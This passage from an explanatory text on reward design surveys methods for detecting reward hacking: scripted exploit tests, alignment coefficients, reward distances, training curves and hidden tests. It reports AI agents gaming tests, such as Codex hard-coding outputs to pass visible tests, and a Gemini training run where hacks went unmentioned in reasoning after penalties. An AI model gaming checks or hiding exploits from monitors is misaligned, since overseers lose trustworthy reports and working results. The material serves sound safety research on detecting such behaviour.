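A designer can also write a short script for each behaviour they fear, run it for a few episodes, and compare its proxy return with its task return. Osei used this kind of test to compare hiding dirt with binning it.

Past failures are a good source of scripts. *MARL-BattleGrounds* (2026), a benchmark of team combat games, reports two failures that its designers found by training teams. Some teams hid at home, and a reward for all healing encouraged a Priest to heal teammates who didn't need it.

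Hiding can earn a team more reward than fighting. In the final version of the reward, a win is worth 1 point, a loss −1 and a draw 0, and each death subtracts 0.05 from every teammate's reward. Suppose a half-trained team wins as often as it loses, and two of its members die in each match. Ignoring the rewards for combat, each agent averages −0.10 by fighting and 0 by hiding until the match is drawn. The designers added a penalty of 0.002 for each time step that an agent spends in its own "Red Zone", so hiding there for more than 50 steps scores lower than fighting.

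*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) includes a similar check in a list of sanity checks for rewards: where people agree that one course of events is better than another, the reward should agree too. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turned this into a score, the *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient*. A person ranks some examples of behaviour, the designer ranks the same examples by their return, and the coefficient measures the agreement:

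coefficient = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only in the reward's ranking, and Y is the number tied only in the person's. A score of 1 means full agreement, and −1 means the rankings are reversed.

Suppose a person ranks making ten soups first, with passing one onion and standing idle tied for last.

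| Handoff bonus | Discount factor | Ranking by return | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Soup, then loop and idling tied | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | Soup, loop, idling | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.95 | Loop, soup, idling | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | Loop, soup, idling | 0 |

The coefficient drops to 0.82 before the loop becomes the best policy, because the bonus already makes a useless activity score higher than doing nothing. The coefficient also has to be calculated with the discount factor used in training, as the two rows for a bonus of 2 show.

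The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient needs only a person's ranking of example trajectories, not a finished "true" reward. Potential-based shaping doesn't affect the score if all the examples start in the same way. In a study with 11 practitioners, Muslimani and colleagues found that those with access to the coefficient chose rewards that trained good policies 41% more often. Designing a reward from scratch is harder than choosing one. In a follow-up, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), the coefficient helped practitioners design rewards, but they still went through about 40 revisions.

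Scripts can only test exploits that someone has imagined, and few people would have thought of the lagoon in CoastRunners. A reward can also pass a scripted test and still teach a team the wrong behavior. With Overcooked's built-in bonuses, the full recipe earns more than the one-onion soup, yet teams trained on them still made one-onion soups.

### The action-preference test

Urgun and Gungor developed a test that looks at single steps instead of whole episodes. It takes a recorded state and runs the simulator forward one step, twice. In one run, the agent presses "interact" while its partner stays put. In the other, both stay put. The difference in the agent's training reward is

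d = reward for interacting − reward for staying

The designer also gives each event a sign, +1 for starting or collecting a soup that matches an order and −1 for starting an incomplete soup or collecting a worthless one. The reward encourages the right choice if d has the same sign as the event, the wrong choice if it has the opposite sign, and neither if d is zero.

For example, a cook holding a dish might face a pot with a finished one-onion soup. Picking up the soup earns the built-in bonus of 5 points and staying put earns nothing, so d = +5.00. The event's sign is −1, so the reward encourages a mistake. Starting a one-onion soup is the error that makes this worthless pickup possible, but its d is 0.00, so the reward doesn't discourage it.

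Urgun and Gungor used 24 recorded mistakes in Forced Coordination, so the test itself takes only 48 simulated steps, compared with 409,600 for a single training run. Before the test, someone must obtain suitable states, from earlier training or from a script, and decide which events help the task.

The test also covers only immediate rewards. In Forced Coordination, placing an onion on the counter earns no immediate reward, but the team can't make soup without doing it. Urgun and Gungor therefore treat an opposed or neutral result as a reason to investigate, and check every repair by training a team.

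### Repairing the soup reward

A language-model agent made the repairs. It read the test results, rewrote the reward as a short program, and could try each draft in training runs a quarter of the normal length. It produced two candidates in each of two rounds. Each candidate then had one full training run, and the one with the highest task return became the starting point for the next round. The search could use as much training as six full runs, so the repair required much more computation than the test.

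| Reward | d for starting a bad soup | d for picking one up | Task return | Invalid soups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in bonuses | 0.00 | +5.00 | 2.0 | 2.60 |
| Round 1: penalise invalid events | −1.00 | −0.50 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| Round 1: share the credit for placing onions | −0.50 | +0.01 | 110.7 | 0.13 |
| Round 2: stop favouring bad pickups | −0.50 | −0.01 | 111.3 | 0.07 |
| Round 2: also credit the supplier for valid soups | −0.50 | −0.01 | 128.7 | 0.27 |

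The first repair passed the action-preference test on both events, but the team delivered nothing. The repair removed the team's incentive to make bad soup but didn't give it a better way to learn to make good soup, and the supplier still earned no reward when its onions went into the pot.

With shared placement credit and a small penalty for holding a dish too early, the next team delivered soup, even though its reward was still 0.01 points higher for a bad dish pickup. Passing the test was therefore neither sufficient nor strictly necessary for success. The test located a fault, but the reward also had to go to the right agent.

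In the second round, both candidates removed the remaining 0.01. The one that also credited the supplier when a cook collected a valid soup reached 128.7 and was selected. Each of these figures comes from a single training run, so the difference between 111.3 and 128.7 could easily be luck. When Urgun and Gungor trained five new teams with the selected reward, the teams averaged 87.2. Some drop is expected when a candidate is selected partly because of a lucky run, an effect known as regressional Goodhart.

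### Did the diagnosis help?

Urgun and Gungor ran the same language-model agent with the same tools but without the diagnostic module, which contained the action-preference test. They also tried a method modelled on Eureka, in which a language model rewrites a reward using statistics from training. The manual reward split the built-in bonuses equally between the cooks.

The table shows results for five new training seeds in Forced Coordination. The last two columns give 95% intervals for how far the agent with the module leads.

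| Source of the reward | Average return | Lead after normal training | Lead after doubled training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent with the module | 87.2 ± 27.4 | | |
| Manual | 65.6 ± 32.7 | −8.8 to 50.3 | −9.6 to 44.3 |
| Eureka-style method | 65.1 ± 15.4 | 2.5 to 41.7 | −13.7 to 28.0 |
| Same agent without the module | 37.3 ± 36.2 | 5.9 to 93.9 | −0.4 to 132.7 |

The interval for the manual reward includes zero, so five seeds don't show that the repaired reward was better than splitting the built-in bonuses. After twice as much training, every interval includes zero. The average for the repaired reward rose to 168.0, but the Eureka-style reward reached 163.1, which suggests the repair mainly helped teams learn faster. The agent without the module remained well behind at 101.9 because two of its five teams earned almost nothing.

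The results also call for caution because each method searched for a reward only once. The five seeds show how training varies with a given reward, but not whether the agent would find an equally good reward if it searched again. The two agents also started from the built-in bonuses, which go only to the acting cook, while the Eureka-style search started from the manual reward, which already included shared credit.

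The module's advantage was small in Asymmetric Advantages, where the average return was 380.4 with it and 372.1 without it. The agent detected the recipe problem there without the module. In the foraging task, the normalised return was 0.882 with the module and 0.747 without it, and the results with the module varied much less between seeds.

### GARDEN

GARDEN, which Urgun published in October 2026, lets the language model inspect source code, recorded play and trained policies, and write its own programs to analyse them, instead of supplying a fixed test. The model designs one reward for a family of related scenarios, and new teams then train with that reward in scenarios the model has not seen.

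In one Overcooked kitchen, the model's own analysis showed that the team was not using the second pot, and a revised reward then raised deliveries from nine to twelve per episode. In a combat scenario, a team trained on an early draft of the reward won only 22 of 256 test battles. The model examined the fights, removed the penalties for individual deaths, kept a shared reward for preserving the team and changed several other terms. The next team, trained on the revised reward, won 238 battles.

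On two unseen kitchens, GARDEN's reward raised the task return by 58.2% and 52.5% over the default reward. These are its win rates in two unseen combat scenarios:

| Reward | 10 marines against 11 | Random teams of 10 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 27.3% | 74.6% | 51.0% |
| Eureka-style method | 87.6% | 70.8% | 79.2% |
| Fixed diagnostics | 91.2% | 77.1% | 84.2% |
| GARDEN | 96.1% | 83.6% | 89.9% |

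The "fixed diagnostics" in this comparison were training statistics such as returns, losses and episode lengths. They didn't include the action-preference test, so the study doesn't show that free investigation is better than testing incentives directly. Urgun also ran each search only once, and had already looked at one of the "unseen" combat scenarios in pilot work.

GARDEN automates trial and error more than it checks a reward before training, and it requires many language-model calls and training runs. Its combat search called the language model 155 times, against 18 for each of the other two methods. For each family, training the six candidates on three development scenarios took 18 runs of about five million steps each, and the language model could trigger up to 12 trial runs of the same length.

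### Measuring the distance between rewards

A designer who has both a proxy and a task reward could also try to measure how different they are without training any agents. Subtracting one from the other doesn't work, because the size of the difference doesn't show whether they rank policies the same way. For example, doubling every reward changes the values but not the ranking, and a tiny reward is numerically close to its negative even though the two rank policies in reverse order.

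Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). It first removes any potential-based shaping by replacing each reward R(s, a, s′) with

R(s, a, s′) + γ × (average reward for leaving s′) − (average reward for leaving s) − γ × (average reward overall)

The averages cover a chosen distribution of actions and next states. A higher potential at s′ raises the reward for entering s′ and lowers the average reward for leaving it by a matching amount, so the two changes cancel.

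A two-state version of the handoff shows the effect. The onion is on either the supplier's side or the cook's side, rewards are not discounted, and the averages weight both next states equally.

| Move | Potential-based reward | After EPIC's adjustment | Plain bonus | After EPIC's adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Onion goes forward | +4 | 0 | +4 | +2 |
| Onion goes back | −4 | 0 | +4 | +2 |
| Onion stays | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 |

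The adjustment removes the harmless shaping completely but leaves some of the plain bonus. EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a sample of moves, so their scale doesn't matter. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which ranges from 0 for equivalent rewards to 1 for opposite ones. In a simple task, a rough estimate of this distance took 17 seconds.

A small EPIC distance limits how much true return the team could lose by following the best policy for the proxy:

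loss ≤ 16K × ‖R‖ × distance / (1 − γ)

Here ‖R‖ is the size of the true reward, and K is large if the best policies make some moves much more often than those moves appear in the sample. The limit is loose because, with γ = 0.99, it multiplies the distance by at least 1,600K and then by ‖R‖.

Gleave and colleagues used a deliberately misleading reward called Mirage to show that the measured distance between two rewards depends on the sample of play. An agent had to go round a wall to reach a goal, and Mirage gave more reward at a spot far from both the start and the usual route. Measured on random play, Mirage's distance from the true reward was 0.017, smaller than that of a learned reward that trained agents well. Measured on expert play, the distance was almost zero. A mixture of random and expert play included visits to the spot, and the distance rose to 0.397. Agents trained on Mirage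 had a return of about −30, compared with −5 for agents trained on the true reward.

The kitchen has the same problem. Cooks who play at random never deliver a soup, so the task reward is zero throughout the sample and can't be correlated with the proxy. Skilled cooks deliver soup but never pass an onion back. The sample would need to include both skilled play and the exploit, so someone would again have to think of the exploit first.

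Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, showed that missing moves also disrupt EPIC's adjustment. In their example, the adjustment removed the shaping completely with a full sample, but it became unstable when a third of the moves were missing and worse when three quarters were. They propose a variant that is less affected by missing moves, but it is no better than a direct comparison when the rewards differ mainly by something other than potential-based shaping.

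In *STARC*, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) criticise EPIC's guarantee because it depends on the size of the reward rather than the range of returns that policies can achieve. If that range is small, the worst possible loss can still occur when the EPIC distance is small. Their STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) distances remove differences in scale, in potential-based shaping, and in how a reward is divided among an action's possible results when the average stays the same. One version does this by estimating the return from each state under a fixed policy, such as acting at random.

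STARC has guarantees in both directions. If training moves from one policy to another that the proxy ranks at least as high, then

true return lost ≤ U × (range of true returns) × distance

where U is a constant for the task. There is also always some pair of policies for which the loss is at least a smaller constant times the same quantity. A large distance therefore means that a bad change is possible, and a distance of zero means that both rewards rank every policy identically. In tests on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random tasks, the correlation with the loss from optimising the wrong reward was 0.856 for one STARC distance and 0.778 for EPIC.

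The estimates are less reliable in larger tasks. For a simulated robot arm, Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of about 0.9 between a reward and a shaped version of itself, when the correct distance was 0. The method still ranked four altered rewards in the expected order, so it may be more useful for choosing between candidates than for certifying one. Nyanhongo and colleagues add that estimating the returns can require about as many resources as training a policy, which removes much of the reason to test a reward before training.

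None of these works defines a distance for teams whose members have different rewards, and Skalse and colleagues leave the multi-agent case to future research. Nyanhongo and colleagues used their variant on teams in the strategy game StarCraft II to identify which of ten team strategies had produced a set of rewards. With the game's own score, the variant was right 76.5% of the time and EPIC 67.4%. But they described each side only by its number of units and the units' average position, and used one score for the whole team, so in effect they compared single agents.

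*ARMS* (2026) proves that, in tasks without randomness, the Nash equilibria stay the same if each agent's new reward ranks all courses of events exactly as its old one did. This gives a condition under which two sets of rewards are equivalent, but it doesn't measure how much they differ otherwise. A measure of that difference would also need a definition of the team's solution, since *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that researchers use several kinds of equilibrium.

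If all the agents share one reward, STARC's upper limit on the loss still applies, because it covers every joint policy, including those that independent agents can reach. However, summing individual rewards into a team total can hide the fault entirely. When Urgun and Gungor moved the supplier's placement credit to the cook, cooperation almost disappeared, but any distance based on the team's total would have been zero.

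## Spotting divergence during and after training

Designers also need to watch a team as it learns, because tests before training can't catch exploits that nobody has imagined. The simplest way is to record the task return separately and plot it beside the proxy return.

### Reading the two curves

At regular intervals, the designer saves a copy of the team's policies, called a *checkpoint*, and runs it in test episodes that aren't used for training. The task return in these episodes is 20 points for each valid soup, with no bonuses. The training reward can include the same 20 points, as it does in Overcooked, but the test results should not be added to it, because agents can also learn to game a check that earns them reward.

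In this invented example, the team earns a bonus of 4 points for each onion handoff:

| Checkpoint | Soups | Handoffs | Task return | Proxy return | Bonuses as share of proxy | Handoffs per soup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 40 | 100% | – |
| 2 | 3 | 15 | 60 | 120 | 50% | 5.0 |
| 3 | 7 | 25 | 140 | 240 | 42% | 3.6 |
| 4 | 4 | 50 | 80 | 280 | 71% | 12.5 |
| 5 | 1 | 85 | 20 | 360 | 94% | 85.0 |

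The proxy return rises at every checkpoint, so a designer who plotted only this would see steady progress. The task return also rises until checkpoint 3. After that, the team loses 60 points by making three fewer soups but gains 100 by making 25 more handoffs. Early stopping would keep the seven soups, but the designer would do better to return to checkpoint 3, correct the bonus and continue training.

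A single drop in task return can be due to chance. If the number of soups has a standard deviation of 2 between episodes, the average task return over four test episodes has a standard error of 20 points, and some drops of 60 points will be due to chance. Over 100 episodes, the standard error is only 4 points.

The curves can also separate without a peak. For example, the teams that made one-onion soups collected bonuses while their task return stayed near zero.

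The true reward can fall suddenly when agents become more capable. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents on nine faulty proxies and varied the size of their neural networks. With four of the proxies, the true reward dropped sharply once the network passed a certain size. In one simulation, the designers wanted short journeys but rewarded a high average speed. Smaller networks merged their car onto a highway, but larger ones stopped it on the on-ramp, which kept the highway traffic moving fast and left the car's passengers stuck. Testing the reward only with a small network would not have revealed this problem.

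### Finding where the fault lies

The two curves show that something has gone wrong, but not which bonus or agent is responsible. One clue is each bonus's share of the total reward. Overcooked's standard bonuses together make up 46% of the total for a team that makes soup properly, but they made up 100% for the five teams that delivered only invalid soup.

This can raise a false alarm at checkpoint 1, where bonuses make up 100% of the reward because the team is still learning the early steps. Their share should fall as the team starts producing soups, and a later rise is the real warning. If the designer is fading the bonuses out, their share falls even when the team's behaviour stays the same, so the designer should calculate it with the original bonus values.

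Another clue is the number of rewarded events per completed task. A soup needs three onion handoffs, so a ratio of 3.6 leaves little waste, while 12.5 suggests that agents are repeating handoffs in a loop. Learners also have high ratios, because they pass onions for soups they never finish, and even a skilled cook may return an onion to clear space. A low ratio can be misleading too. Those five teams used only about one onion per delivery, which looks efficient if no one checks whether the soups were valid.

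Designers should also look at each training run separately, since averages hide faults that affect only some runs, as probably happened in Sheng and Paleja's handoff experiment. If a bonus causes a loop in one run in four, a designer who trains three teams has a 42% chance of seeing no loop. With twelve teams, the chance is 3%. A run that delivers no soup may be gaming the reward, or it may never have learned to cook, in which case it will have earned few bonuses.

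Swapping partners can show which agent is at fault. Suppose the designer pairs a trained supplier with a scripted cook that takes every onion to a pot. If the pair makes soup, the supplier can still do its job, and the problem is in the trained cook or in how the two trained agents behave together. If the supplier stands waiting for its onion to come back, it has learned the loop.

Agents often do worse with unfamiliar partners anyway. To find out how large a drop is normal, the designer could train several teams without the suspect bonus and swap their members as well. The test would count against the bonus only if the teams trained with it had a larger drop.

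How coordinated a team looks is a poor guide to how well it performs. In *Emergent Coalitions in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ševčík (2026) trained teams of two knights and two archers to survive waves of enemies, using seven different rewards. How often teammates attacked the same enemy, how closely they stayed together and how differently they behaved reflected a team's style rather than its performance. The knights' survival was the best predictor of how long a team lasted. Only knights could break some enemies' shields, and the link between the knights' survival and the team's weakened when archers could break them too.

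### Comparing a team with a trusted one

In some tasks, designers can observe the true outcome only occasionally or never. Pan and colleagues proposed looking instead for behaviour that differs from that of a *trusted policy*, which people have checked and found acceptable but not the best possible.

They built a test called Polynomaly from 74 policies trained in traffic and Covid simulators. The detectors run an unknown policy and, at intervals, compare its action probabilities with those of the trusted policy in the same situation. The score for the whole run is either the average of these differences or their range. The researchers then calculated how often a randomly chosen bad policy scored higher than a randomly chosen acceptable one, where guessing would give 50%. These are the results for one way of measuring the differences:

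| Simulator and fault in the reward | Average difference | Range of differences |
|---|---|---|
| Merging traffic, wrong weights | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merging traffic, speed measured only near the merge | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merging traffic, speed instead of journey time | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Traffic bottleneck, wrong weights | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| Covid response, political cost ignored | 59.5% | 88.1% |

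Neither score was reliable everywhere, and a designer wouldn't know in advance which one to use. When the reward led cars to stop on the on-ramp, the average difference was barely better than guessing. The test was also easier than real use because it excluded policies whose true reward made them hard to classify.

Any such detector can flag an improvement as a fault, because a team has to behave differently from the trusted one to outperform it. In the kitchen, it might flag cooks who found a faster route as readily as cooks who pass an onion back and forth.

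*Correlated Proxies* explains why unusual behaviour is a reason to worry. Designers usually picture ordinary behaviour and choose a reward that correlates with the goal under that behaviour. Among ordinary drivers, for example, higher speeds correlate with shorter journey times. The paper defines a correlated proxy as one whose correlation r with the true reward is positive across the situations and actions that occur under some *base policy*. The proxy is hackable if a policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the base policy.

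Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan tested this definition in five settings, including the on-ramp simulation. In each, the correlation held under the base policy but broke down after training on the proxy, and the true reward fell below the base policy's. Human drivers hardly ever stop indefinitely on an on-ramp, so we can't tell from ordinary traffic whether speed is still a good proxy when a car stops that way.

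They also proved a limit on the damage:

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

Both gains are measured relative to the base policy, in standard deviations of each reward under that policy. The term χ² measures how far the new policy's mix of situations and actions has moved from the base policy's.

Suppose r is 0.8 and the proxy gain is 2. If χ² is 1, the true gain is at least (2 − 0.6)/0.8 = 1.75. If χ² is 25, the lower bound is −1.25, so the true reward may have fallen. A designer with a good estimate of r can therefore sometimes confirm an improvement without measuring the new policy's true reward. The formula doesn't apply if the new policy does anything the base policy never does, such as passing an onion back.

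Training can include a penalty for moving away from the base policy. These are the median true rewards, in thousands, for two of the settings:

| Training method | Traffic | Blood glucose control |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −72.6 |
| Proxy alone | −57.38 | −599.0 |
| Proxy, with a penalty for different actions | −1.29 | −74.8 |
| Proxy, with a penalty for different situations and actions | −1.15 | −47.6 |
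| True reward | −0.93 | −43.4 |

In the glucose task, giving slightly less insulin each time hardly changes the action probabilities, but over many steps it moves the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. This may also explain some of the failures in Polynomaly, where the detectors compared only actions. The table shows the best penalty strength for each method. A designer without access to the true reward would have to guess that strength.

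Designers could also track the correlation between proxy and task returns at each checkpoint, but a high correlation doesn't rule out divergence. Pan and colleagues found that whole-episode returns usually remained positively correlated after the true reward had dropped. The correlation shows only that, at a given checkpoint, episodes with higher proxy returns tend to have higher task returns. All of those episodes can still have lower task returns than episodes from earlier in training.

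*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) later used the same definition to judge repairs. It proves that the rewards its method repairs are not hackable, meaning that maximising them can't make the agent do worse than the reference policy.

### Hidden tests and model judges

When language-model agents write programs, passing the tests they can see is a proxy for writing a correct program. Hidden tests measure correctness separately. A second language model can also read the program and judge whether it cheats.

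Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EvilGenie*, compared these methods on 154 programming problems. They held back 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten, and left the rest in a file the agents could read and edit. The agents were 2025 versions of OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI.

Fourteen submissions passed every visible test but failed a hidden one. On review, seven were reward hacks, such as programs that hard-coded the expected answers. Three used shortcuts that didn't solve the general problem, and four were honest attempts that ran too slowly or missed an unusual case. Another three of Claude's shortcuts passed every test, including the hidden ones. Some cheating programs failed even the visible tests, so reviewing only successful submissions would miss them.

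The model judges did better. On problems with clear instructions, GPT-5 wrongly flagged one of the submissions from Codex and Claude Code and missed no known hacks. When Gabor and colleagues included nine problems with faulty or overly strict tests, GPT-5 missed two of 12 hacks and wrongly flagged three of 296 submissions. Both misses involved a problem with an incorrect test, which the judge couldn't see.

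These figures may overstate the judges' accuracy. People reviewed only 27 problems in full, nearly all because an automatic method had flagged them, and spot-checked some of the others, so a hack that every method missed would probably not be counted. The problems were also short. Gabor and colleagues report that the evaluator METR found the same miss rate for GPT-5 on more complex tasks, 16.7%, but a false-alarm rate of 4.6%, compared with 1% in their own study.

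Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, used hidden tests on much larger programs, from a file parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The visible tests check one feature at a time, while the hidden tests check whether the features work together. The measure of reward hacking is

gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

Nearly all the agents did well on the visible tests, but the gap varied widely. Its 90th percentile rose by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in program size. The largest gap was 21 points among programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points among those over 25,000. But size explained only about a fifth of the variation, so it only roughly predicts the gap for any one program.

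In the worst example, Codex built a "compiler" that contained a 2,900-line table of ready-made outputs for the visible tests. It passed 97% of those tests and none of the hidden ones. An earlier attempt in the same run was a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search procedure chose the table because it selected programs by their score on the visible tests.

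A large gap between visible and hidden test results can occur without cheating. One database program passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones because the agent had written each feature separately and the parts could not share information. Zhao and colleagues found that such failures were much more common than deliberate exploits. The same failure could easily occur if an orchestrator gave each feature to a different subagent and rewarded each subagent for passing its own tests.

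When the agents could also see tests that combined features, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the database task but grew by 25 points on the C compiler.

*SpecBench* did not test model judges, so the two studies don't settle which method is better for large programs. The judges' success in *EvilGenie* may not carry over. Zhao and colleagues cite TRACE, a collection of 517 recorded runs in which GPT-5.2 detected only 63% of hacks. Hidden tests can show that a large program doesn't work, and a judge or a person can then look for the reason.

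### Reading a model's reasoning

A language model's written reasoning can reveal an exploit directly. Çağatan and Zhao also gave the Boat Race task to models without further training. One of these, GPT-5-mini, wrote that it had been going back and forth between two tiles, then kept doing so.

Training can remove this evidence without removing the behaviour. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's reasoning too. In the results, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning over the course of training, while features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

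If the total number of hacks rose by 26%, the number the model didn't mention roughly quadrupled, from 11 to 46 for every 100 hacks at the start. Mentions of hacking fell, so anyone who counted only those would have concluded that the model was improving. In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, mentions stayed about level, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop.

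The model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its hacks at the end, so reading its reasoning remained useful. But a fall in mentions doesn't show that the model is hacking less unless someone also checks its solutions. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives this case as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning. The same caution presumably applies to the messages that agents in a team send each other.

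### When the goal has no reliable measure

All these checks are easier when someone can measure success. *Countdown-Code*, a test environment for language models, uses mathematical puzzles whose answers a program can check, but notes that true rewards often take substantial resources to compute or can't be computed at all. For instance, a simulator that counts soups can't measure how often a cook was a considerate partner, and no simple score measures how well a team of research agents shared its findings.

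People can review recordings in such cases and notice things that a score misses. One of Çağatan and Zhao's tasks tests whether an agent avoids interfering with its own interruption. Qwen3-235B-Thinking got close to the highest possible hidden reward, which looked like safe behaviour. When the researchers read its reasoning, they found it had mistaken the interruption tile for an item to collect.

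Reviewers may disagree about what counts as gaming. Gabor and colleagues point out that an agent could be cheating or helping when it edits a faulty test to accept all correct answers. Designers should settle such questions before the review, or the standard may shift from one recording to the next.

Reviewing every episode is rarely practical, but a random sample can put an upper bound on how common a problem is. If a team games its reward in 5% of episodes, a random sample of 20 recordings has a 36% chance of containing no example, and a sample of 60 has a 5% chance. As a rule of thumb, n randomly chosen recordings with no gaming rule out rates above about 3/n with 95% confidence, so ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 such recordings.

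Reviewers can also use random samples to estimate how much an automatic monitor misses, which they can't do by reviewing only flagged episodes. Suppose a monitor flags 40 episodes out of 1,000 and reviewers confirm 30 of them. The reviewers then check a random 100 of the 960 unflagged episodes and find two more cases. This suggests that the monitor missed about 19 in total and caught roughly 61% of the gaming. But with only two cases in the sample, the true number missed could be anywhere from about 2 to 68.

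Reviewers watching a sample of recordings will miss faults they don't recognise. A handoff may look sensible in every recording even if the team would do better without it, and reviewers would need to compare the team with one trained on a different reward to find out. Their verdicts also need to stay out of training, because if cooks earned points whenever a reviewer thought a handoff looked purposeful, they could learn to make purposeful-looking handoffs without serving any more soup.
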